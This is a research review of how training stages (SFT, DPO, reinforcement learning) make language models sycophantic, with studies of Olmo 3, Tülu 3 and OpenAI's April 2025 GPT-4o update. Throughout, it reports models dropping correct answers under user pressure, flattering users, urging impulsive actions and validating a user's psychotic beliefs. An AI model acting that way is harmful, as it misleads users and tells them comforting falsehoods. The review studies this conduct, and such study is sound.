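Training could make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user doubts it, without making its advice more considerate. Suppose a user asks which planet is hottest, the model correctly answers Venus, and the user replies that this doesn't sound right. An earlier checkpoint kindly explains that Venus is hotter than Mercury because its atmosphere traps heat. A later checkpoint apologizes and switches to Mercury. If both checkpoints would advise someone in love with a friend to write a gentle letter, they get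 the same score on the TRAIT question about that situation.

Researchers have long disagreed about which training stage makes models sycophantic. Perez and colleagues gave models a short user biography that included an opinion, then asked a question on the same subject. Large pretrained models already tended to side with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* studied finished assistants instead, and found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Many later papers cited this as evidence that preference training causes sycophancy, usually without testing earlier checkpoints.

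Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to the use of one word for two behaviours. They use "deference" for when a model leans towards a claim in the prompt before it has answered, and "capitulation" for when it drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. Perez and colleagues had measured deference.

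### Giving up a correct answer

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports how often Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 capitulate after each stage of chat training. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and challenged every answer in 11 ways that named no other answer, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. Six further challenges each named a specific wrong option. Every model in the study had answered all 1,000 questions correctly at first, so the rate below is the percentage of challenges that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

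| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B, no alternative named | Olmo 3 7B, wrong option named | Tülu 3 8B, no alternative named | Tülu 3 8B, wrong option named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| RLVR | 33.0% | 94.5% | 5.3% | 65.7% |

When the user named no alternative, Olmo 3 gave way more than twice as often after DPO as before it, while Tülu 3's rate fell by more than a third. DPO therefore doesn't consistently increase or decrease this behaviour. When the user named a wrong option, Olmo 3 already gave way almost every time after SFT, so DPO could hardly raise the rate further.

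The test is narrow. It used only questions that every model answered correctly, which left 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042, mostly simple factual ones. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not politely defend their first answer. The study included no base models.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did include them in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three published tests on every main checkpoint of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and the smaller SmolLM3. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints.

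| Test | What counts as sycophantic | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Changing a correct mathematical or medical answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Opinion questions from Perez and colleagues | Giving the answer that matches the user's stated view (50% is neutral) | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
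| ELEPHANT | Validating feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training isn't the main cause of sycophancy. In all nine pairings of a model family with a test, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. This measure slightly favours their conclusion, because the scores include sycophancy already present in the base model. On the opinion questions, Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points at SFT and another 7.2 at DPO, so DPO accounted for about 36% of the rise over those two stages. For Olmo 3, the largest rise on these questions came at RLVR, after preference training had ended.

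DPO appears to have made Olmo 3 more likely to give in when a user merely expresses doubt, which it had seldom done before. That would explain why its rate on SycEval rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% at DPO, despite the doubling in the other study. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, and some add an invented citation. Olmo 3 didn't give in to challenges of that kind more often on the MMLU questions either.

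A change in these rates can also mislead, because it depends on how firmly the model held its first answer. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the model's lead, which is how much more probable it finds its own answer $\hat a$ than the suggested one $x$, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{lead} = \log p(\hat a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead}_{\text{before}} - \text{lead}_{\text{after}}$$

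The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested one 0.20, a lead of 1.1 in log-probability. A claim that pushes it by 1.5 changes its answer. After chat training, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01, a lead of about 4.6, and the same claim pushes the model by 3. The chat model keeps its answer even though the claim influenced it twice as much.

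Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and found that chat training made the typical lead between two and twenty times larger. They then compared answers that different checkpoints held equally firmly. Every base model showed deference and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Chat training changed the strength of these preferences but rarely their order.

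When the user only expressed doubt, the base models largely kept their answers, but every chat-trained checkpoint capitulated more often than its base model. In Tülu 3, capitulation was most frequent after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased at each training stage. In all three studies, then, DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer.

Olmo 3 may have learned unusually early to give way when users disagree. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open training runs. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on each of 240 moral questions themselves, so every checkpoint started from the same answer. They then measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict after the user stated the opposite opinion than after a neutral remark.

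For Olmo 3, that difference jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps after instruction data entered its base training. It was 54 points in the finished base model, and Instruct training lowered it somewhat. This is consistent with the doubling at DPO, because Huang and Cai compared the final model with its base and tested verdicts that the model had not chosen.

They also examined which questions a model yields on under pressure. They used earlier Olmo 3 checkpoints to predict the final Instruct model's pattern, after accounting for the answers that a model drops without any pressure. The SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining prediction error, and the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. So a model's average can stay fairly level during preference training while the questions it yields on change.

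### Sympathy and frankness

The ELEPHANT test measures something closer to warmth than any test of factual answers does. One part uses 2,000 internet forum posts about personal conflicts where the community decided that the writer was in the wrong. A judge model records whether each reply validates the writer's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the writer's account of the situation. Yang and colleagues report these three results separately.

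| Source of the replies | Validates feelings | Avoids direct guidance | Accepts the writer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base, coherent replies only | 19.6% | 10.3% | 95.9% |
| Olmo 3 SFT | 74.0% | 65.8% | 87.7% |
| Olmo 3 DPO | 87.6% | 83.9% | 70.5% |
| Olmo 3 RLVR | 82.4% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 55.6% | 67.2% | 92.5% |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 51.1% | 82.8% | 91.0% |
| Tülu 3 RLVR | 52.6% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
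| People | 6.7% | 4.2% | 64.6% |

SFT increased sympathy far more than the other training stages did. Olmo 3's base model validated the writer's feelings in about a fifth of its coherent replies, and the SFT model did so in about three quarters. The base model's figures are rough because only 15% of its replies to these posts were coherent and responsive. The result is useful evidence for the demonstration account because it comes from written replies to people with a problem rather than choices between lettered options.

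DPO then changed the three behaviours in different ways. Olmo 3 became more sympathetic and less direct, but it also questioned the writer's version of events more often. Tülu 3 also became less direct, while its sympathy fell slightly. An average over the three behaviours or a single label such as "agreeable" would hide most of these differences. A reply that acknowledges someone's distress and then disputes their account is kind without being sycophantic in the usual sense.

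Yang and colleagues also tried to locate sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each finished model's activations that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that disagree, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. Their examples often described named people and used words such as "pleased" and "glad". On average, preference data scored about the same as SFT data, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples.

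DPO learns from the difference between two answers rather than their average, so the comparison of volume is weak evidence about its effect. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families.

### How neutral pairs can teach a model to give way

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on about 260,000 preference pairs. For 125,000 of them, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answers and a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answers. This approach, called delta learning, assumes that a student model can learn from the difference in quality between two teachers even if neither is especially good. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

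*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* repeated the DPO stage with each half of the data separately. Training on only the strong-and-weak pairs raised capitulation from 12.5% to 38.1%, more than training on the full dataset did. Training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged raised it to 21.1%.

The content of the pairs doesn't explain this. Only 4% of them are conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. A judge model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's position. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Taken at face value, training on these pairs should make a model resist false claims.

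The mathematics of DPO suggests how a habit can pass through such pairs anyway. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers to a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}$$

These are exactly the odds that the Bradley–Terry model gives if the reward for an answer is $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. Putting that reward into the formula for the best possible model gives

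$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training favours anything the strong model writes more often than the weak one, whether or not the developers wanted it, because this formula has no term for quality.

Preference training that favours a strong model's answers over a weak model's can even make a habit more common in the student than in the strong model. Suppose an accommodating turn of phrase appears in 4% of the strong model's answers, 1% of the weak model's and 2% of the student's. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the student's odds of using the phrase by about 4.1, which raises its rate to 7.8%, nearly twice the strong model's. SFT on the strong model's answers would move the student towards 4%. No single pair would look suspicious, because most answers from both models don't contain the phrase.

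The experimental results fit this account fairly well. Qwen3-32B gave way to 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, but the student trained with DPO to prefer Qwen3-32B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's gave way to 38.1%. SFT on the chosen answers from the full dataset raised the student's rate only to 21.3%. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers, including SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO did. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers were always the chosen ones, the student's rate fell to 0.6%.

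Across 15 students with different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates, though individual results fit this pattern less closely.

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | The teachers' own rates | Student's rate (12.5% before DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | 0.6% |
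| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 6.6% |

The OLMo 2 teachers are the best evidence that sycophancy passes from teacher to student, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and choosing its answers raised the student's rate. In the last two rows, by contrast, Qwen3-14B gave way slightly less than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing its answers nearly doubled the student's rate. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models may also encourage capitulation. Perhaps stronger models more readily follow the user's latest request.

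The signal is spread thinly through the data. The student's rate reached 14.3% with 10,000 randomly chosen strong-and-weak pairs and 31.1% with 75,000, about the same as the official DPO checkpoint. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the behaviour. Zephyr's higher neuroticism after DPO could have a similarly hidden source, though this is only a guess.

The choice of preference data can reverse the effect of DPO on the same model. Tülu 3's developers used GPT-judged pairs from many models, and its capitulation rate fell to 7.0% at DPO. When the researchers restarted from the same SFT checkpoint, the rate rose to 28.6% with Olmo 3's preference data and to 27.0% with the two Qwen models' answers to Tülu 3's own prompts.

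The formula describes how the student should answer the prompts in its training data, but almost none of those prompts include a user who objects to a correct answer. Nobody has yet shown why a contrast between ordinary answers carries over to cases where a user does object.

### Why steering gave the opposite impression

Olmo 3's capitulation rate, measured with no persona vector added, more than doubled from SFT to DPO. Yet Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding their sycophantic persona vector had less effect after DPO than after SFT. A steering effect is a rise from the model's ordinary score, so it can shrink because the model is already more sycophantic by default.

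The two studies also tested different behaviours. The steering experiment scored written answers to 20 neutral prompts, while the capitulation test counted the times a model changed its answer under pressure. According to work cited in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers*, flattery and sycophantic agreement have separate directions in a model's activations, so a vector for one may not control the other.

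Yang and colleagues' steering results show that this kind of measure can be uneven. Adding their vector raised the judged sycophancy of the finished Tülu 3 from 21.5 to 41.8 out of 100, but that of Olmo 3 only from 27.2 to 28.0. Subtracting it lowered Olmo 3's score to 16.2. They attribute the small increase for Olmo 3 to the layer their selection rule picked, since steering at another layer worked better.

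### What happened to Olmo 3's values

Preference training also changed how far Olmo 3 goes along with requests. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) measured the values that the model's answers express at each training stage. They used 43,960 questions, each implicitly setting two of 265 values against each other. For every question, Claude 4 Opus had written 14 sample answers, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour of each value. A judge model compared Olmo 3's answer with these samples and scored it from 0 to 6 on each value, and the value with the higher score won.

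The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these contests into a ranking, this time of values instead of answers. A value ranks high if it tends to win, particularly against others that also win often.

The ranking of values changed most during the SFT of the Instruct version and during DPO. It changed less during the earlier SFT on reasoning examples and least during the final reinforcement learning. Values related to safety, such as responsiveness to trauma and suitability for the user's age, rose during SFT, when the demonstrations included explicit safety data. They then fell during DPO, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose. In one case, Olmo 3 began to validate a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO.

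Sun and colleagues conclude that reduced refusal accounts for most of the shift at DPO. For some values, the sample answers that favour the value most strongly are refusals. A model can support intellectual property rights, for instance, by declining to copy a protected work. If DPO makes a model refuse less, measured support for all such values will fall together. This can look like a broad change of character even if the model weighs none of the values differently in an ordinary answer.

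They also wrote a new version of the test whose questions and sample answers avoid refusals. The changes in values were still somewhat related to how closely each value was tied to refusal in the original test. A general tendency towards caution therefore seems to link these values even when no answer is a refusal.

Refusing fewer requests makes a model more agreeable in some facets but not in others. It makes the model more compliant, but helping with a harmful request isn't considerate towards the people it might hurt. TRAIT's questions are about everyday dilemmas that a model seldom has reason to refuse, so TRAIT scores would probably reflect little of this change.

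The researchers could partly predict the changes at DPO without training the model. They first found a direction $\mathbf{u}_v$ in the SFT model's activations for each value $v$, using the sample answers. Then they averaged the difference between the model's activations on the chosen and the rejected answers over the preference dataset $D$, and measured how far that average pointed along each direction:

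$$\hat\Delta_v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_d^{\text{chosen}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_d^{\text{rejected}}\right)\cdot\mathbf{u}_v$$

A large positive result predicts that the value will rise more than others. The predicted order of the changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual order, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. That is good for a calculation that uses only the data and the starting model. However, the calculation doesn't predict how much each value will change, and the researchers suspect that it mainly detects the change in refusal. Using 1% of the data gave similar predictions, so this signal is also spread across many pairs.

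The contrast within a pair does not always predict how training will change the model. In another experiment, they trained the Olmo 3 SFT model on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than what the model would have written by itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

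OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, became noticeably more sycophantic after a change in its rewards. OpenAI finished releasing the updated model on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

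OpenAI trains these updates by SFT on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

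A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. The primary reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a reward based on users' thumbs ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the total reward is 60% primary and 40% thumbs, the frank reply scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.66. If the model initially gave the two replies equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, adding the thumbs reward lowers the optimal probability of the frank reply from about 95% to 35%, even though each reward's own scores stay the same.

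OpenAI had said a few days earlier, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become overly supportive but disingenuous. Both statements point to the reward stage, and they come from the only people who could inspect the training.

OpenAI's update is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because it combined several changes, including some to memory and to the freshness of the data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no sycophancy rates for versions with and without the new reward. The case does show that a company can accidentally make a finished assistant more flattering.

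OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so the company launched it. The release process did not include a test for sycophancy, and the only warning came from expert testers who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

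## When one trait is taught both ways, which method changes the model more?

In released chat models, SFT and preference training differ in data and order as well as method, so comparing the two stages isn't a fair test of the methods. Some researchers have instead picked a trait, built training data for it and taught it by more than one method. In these experiments, both SFT and DPO can change a trait a great deal, and neither has the larger effect on every test.

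### The same answers for SFT and DPO

*BIG5-CHAT* offers the closest comparison because it uses the same answers for both methods. Its researchers began with about 846,000 Facebook posts and their authors' Big Five scores. For each trait, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write like people in the top or bottom third. They then combined this "expert" with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model by adding the scores that the two models gave each possible next token:

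$$z_{\text{combined}} = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{expert}}$$

Here $z$ is a token's raw score before the model converts it to a probability, and $\gamma$, the expert's weight, was 0.5. Suppose the large model scores "grateful" and "fine" equally, and the expert scores "grateful" 2 points higher. The combined score for "grateful" is then 1 point higher than for "fine", so "grateful" is about 2.7 times as likely.

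For each of 10,000 social situations, the combined model wrote one reply showing a high level of each trait and one showing a low level, which produced 100,000 short dialogues. In one situation, Sharif has helped a stressed friend and asks how she is feeling. The agreeable reply thanks him warmly, while the disagreeable one rejects his sympathy and accuses him of trying to win her favour. To teach high agreeableness, SFT uses only the agreeable reply, while DPO also uses the disagreeable one as the rejected answer.

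The researchers trained Llama 3 Instruct models of both sizes and gave them two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. The table shows agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 5. In cells with two scores, the first is for the high level and the second is for the low level.

| Questionnaire and model size | Original model | Instruction only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
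| Big Five Inventory, 8B | 3.0 | 4.9, 2.4 | 5.0, 1.2 | 4.8, 1.0 |
| Big Five Inventory, 70B | 4.6 | 4.9, 1.5 | 5.0, 1.6 | 5.0, 1.8 |
| IPIP-NEO, 8B | 3.2 | 4.6, 2.3 | 4.0, 1.8 | 4.5, 1.2 |
| IPIP-NEO, 70B | 4.0 | 4.8, 1.1 | 4.9, 1.0 | 4.9, 1.0 |

*BIG5-CHAT* reports no substantial difference between SFT and DPO on the questionnaires, and their averages over all five traits are similar. DPO had one clear failure, which was that it didn't separate high from low neuroticism in the smaller model. On the IPIP-NEO, that model scored 3.8 for neuroticism when trained towards the high level with DPO and 3.7 when trained towards the low level. With SFT, it scored 4.3 and 2.0.

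We can learn little from the questionnaires about the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters. The trained models took the test with an instruction that named the trait and the level, so the fair comparison is with an untrained model given a similar instruction. In the larger model, the instruction alone produced a gap between high and low agreeableness of 3.4 points on one questionnaire and 3.7 on the other. Training changed those gaps by at most 0.2 points, and many scores were already at or near the end of the scale.

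Training had a larger effect on the smaller model. On the Big Five Inventory, both methods widened the gap from 2.5 to 3.8 points. On the IPIP-NEO, DPO widened it from 2.3 to 3.3, while SFT left it almost unchanged.

DPO also did better in free text. The researchers had the models reply in new social situations and used a classifier to check whether each reply showed the intended level of the trait. DPO's advantage was statistically significant, and SFT did about as well as an instruction alone.

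One likely reason is that DPO trains the model on the differences between the two replies. But the classifier was trained to distinguish high from low levels of a trait on the same Facebook posts as the experts, so it may also give higher scores to quirks of those posts that a human reader wouldn't recognize as personality.

DPO also had larger side effects. The original 70-billion-parameter model averaged 54.5% on a set of reasoning tests. The version trained for high agreeableness averaged 60.4% after SFT and 49.7% after DPO. The high-neuroticism version scored 59.4% on mathematics after SFT but 22.1% after DPO. SFT also produced relations between traits that were closer to those in people than DPO did. DPO may therefore change a model more overall without giving it a more lifelike personality.

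### An early comparison with RLHF

*BIG5-CHAT* did not test RLHF with a separate reward model. In *Extroversion or Introversion?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared RLHF with SFT and continued pretraining, in which a model learns to predict more text. They started from three finished chat models that are old and small by current standards: Llama 2 Chat 13B, Qwen Chat 7B and ChatGLM2 6B.

Their traits came from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people by four either-or preferences, such as extraversion versus introversion and thinking versus feeling. Agreeableness isn't one of them, and *BIG5-CHAT* notes that critics consider the indicator less reliable and less valid than the Big Five.

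Chen and colleagues used a 200-item questionnaire with five versions of the instructions. A trait's score $R$ is its share of the points for its pair. For example, a model with 137 points for extraversion and 67 for introversion has an extraversion score of 67%. Their main measure is the change in the score of the trait they were trying to teach:

$$\text{efficacy} = R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}$$

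They also report a success rate, the share of the eight traits that rose and finished above 50%. A rise from 30% to 48% therefore counts as a failure despite an efficacy of 18 points, while a rise from 51% to 52% counts as a success with an efficacy of 1 point.

An instruction in the prompt usually changed the scores most, followed by SFT, RLHF and continued pretraining. SFT had a larger effect than RLHF in five of six comparisons. In Llama 2 Chat, SFT raised the chosen trait by 15.3 points on average, and an instruction raised it by about 22. SFT was the more dependable method, with a 100% success rate for single traits in both Llama 2 Chat and Qwen Chat.

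This ranking is weak evidence that SFT is inherently stronger than RLHF, because the two methods used different information. For SFT, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 2,500 answers for each trait while playing a character who had it. For RLHF, the small model had to produce its own answers to the same questions, guided by a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs. The reward models were also small, and Chen and colleagues suggest that errors in the small model and its reward model may have compounded, and that RLHF might do better with larger models.

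The low rank of continued pretraining has a similar problem. The training used 80,000 human-written texts for each trait, but its learning rate was only a hundredth of SFT's. Part of that difference is normal, because SFT here trained only a small set of added weights, which usually calls for a higher rate. Still, the result can't show how much personality a model could acquire from a full pretraining run.

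### What DPO and reinforcement learning add after SFT

Liu and colleagues controlled both the data and the order of the training stages. Besides the opinions of Democrats and Republicans, they used survey answers grouped by education level and by whether the person was an evangelical Protestant. They compared SFT alone with four longer sequences that added DPO, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, or both in either order.

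Every sequence began with SFT because the base models could not take the test. When asked to choose a numbered option, all three chose the first one on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so their answers could not be used to measure opinions. SFT taught them to answer with the number of the option they favoured. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of DPO only after SFT, not on an untouched base model.

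To isolate the last stage, the researchers used evenly balanced data in all the earlier ones. Most models then entered the last stage with no strong preference for either group. The researchers varied the share $p$ of answers from the first group in the last stage's data, and measured the share $a$ that the finished model gave, counting only answers that matched one of the two groups. The amplification is how much further the model leans than its data:

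$$A(p)=\begin{cases}a-p, & p>0.5\\ p-a, & p<0.5\end{cases}$$

If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer to 90% of questions, the amplification is 20 percentage points. The table averages the published results over three base models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
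|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

SFT and DPO had almost equally strong effects on the questions that training covered. DPO's learning rate was one fortieth of SFT's, so larger steps can't explain its result. DPO's strong effect is also consistent with Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, which widened the gap between chosen and rejected opinions. On questions that training didn't cover, the models still leaned in the same direction as their data, but less strongly.

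The order of DPO and GRPO made a large difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident in its answers that its samples vary too little for GRPO to train on. DPO doesn't depend on varied samples, so it can still have a strong effect after GRPO.

The near tie between SFT and DPO also depends on counting only each model's most likely answer. When the researchers used the full probabilities, amplification fell for every sequence, and most for SFT. On evenly balanced data, the models' confidence was below 0.25 after SFT and about 0.7 after DPO, on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). TRAIT also counts only the most likely option, so two methods could produce the same trait score even if the model's preferences were much stronger after one than the other.

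When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their opinions followed the proportions in the data much more closely. Both results come from survey questions with numbered options, so they may not hold for a warm manner in conversation.

### Does a trained trait last?

A trait that appears on only one test could be a learned way of answering that test. Chen and colleagues tested how firmly models held their traits by telling them to show the opposite personality. In Qwen Chat, the reversed instruction had an efficacy of 17.8 points when the original trait came from another instruction but only 1.5 when it came from SFT, though it still succeeded for half of the SFT traits. They did not run this test on their RLHF models, so the results don't show whether preference training makes a trait more or less durable than SFT does.

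Rajput and colleagues found that SFT on personal essays made questionnaire answers steadier but not more accurate. They also tried DPO and ORPO (a preference method with no reference model), and neither did better than SFT overall.

The essays are a likely reason. The rejected essay in each pair came from a random person with a different profile, so the two essays could differ in subject and life history as well as personality. *BIG5-CHAT* reports that a classifier trained on the same collection of essays identified trait levels only 50–60% of the time, compared with about 94% for the Facebook posts. If a classifier can barely detect a trait in the data, a model can't learn much about that trait from the data through either SFT or DPO.

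Training may change what a model writes without changing its self-reports. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to express emotions such as anger and joy in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. Emotions are passing states rather than traits, but the methods are the same. The table shows how often the model conveyed the intended emotion in open-ended answers, and how often it chose that emotion when asked how it felt.

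| Method | Open-ended answers | Multiple-choice self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% |

These figures don't show that SFT is better than DPO, since the two used different datasets and SFT ran for 16 times as many steps. Both trained versions expressed the emotion more often than they reported it, which fits the weak link between self-report and behaviour in finished chat models.

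Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, had more success carrying traits over to new questionnaires. They used SFT and DPO for different purposes. The first stage kept the chat model's weights fixed and trained a small network to turn Big Five scores into 64 vectors, which the model processes before the user's message. The training data were dialogues, mostly from *BIG5-CHAT*, and two questionnaires answered in character. This produced clear traits but less natural conversation.

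DPO then made the conversation more natural. For each personality, the model wrote five candidate replies, and a judge model rated how natural each one was and what personality it conveyed. The reward was

$$r(y)=\nu(y)-\lambda\,\text{RMSE}\big(\hat{\mathbf b}(y),\mathbf b\big)$$

where $\nu$ is the naturalness of reply $y$ from 0 to 100, $\mathbf b$ is the intended set of trait scores and $\hat{\mathbf b}$ is the judge's estimate of it. RMSE is the typical size of the error across the five traits, and $\lambda$ was 1. A reply with a naturalness of 80 that misses the personality by 30 points gets 50. One with a naturalness of 65 that misses by 5 gets 60, so it wins. The best and worst candidates formed each pair.

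On two questionnaires not used in training, the finished models' scores correlated with the intended trait levels at 0.97–0.99. People who read conversations between two such models picked the one with more of the trait 78.7% of the time, where chance would be 50%. DPO can evidently improve a model's style without erasing a trait from the earlier stage. But the reward explicitly protected the trait, which ordinary preference data don't do.

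A model can also pass its leanings on to other models. Liu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then fine-tuned smaller student models on the answers. The students' opinions shifted towards their teachers' in every combination, including when student and teacher came from different model families. Teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO passed on the most, and those trained with SFT and then DPO the least. Demonstrations on neutral subjects may therefore pass on some of a teacher's character.

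Most of these tests use questionnaires or conversations. A persona trained in chat can fade when the model works as an agent, for instance in the emails it writes while using software tools. None of these comparisons shows whether SFT or DPO better preserves the persona in that kind of work.

### From purpose-built data to ordinary training

Data built to teach a trait is far more one-sided than what developers normally use. If Lee and colleagues' classifier labelled the high-agreeableness data in *BIG5-CHAT* perfectly, the demonstrations would have a trait balance of +100 and the preference pairs +200, because every chosen answer is agreeable and every rejected one is disagreeable. In Tülu 2's training data, both balances for agreeableness were within one point of zero.

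The experiments therefore show what each method can do but don't establish what it did in an ordinary training run. DPO can change a trait, even though it barely changed Tülu 2's agreeableness. SFT can teach agreeableness from warm replies, but that doesn't prove Tülu 2 learned it from warmth in its own demonstrations.
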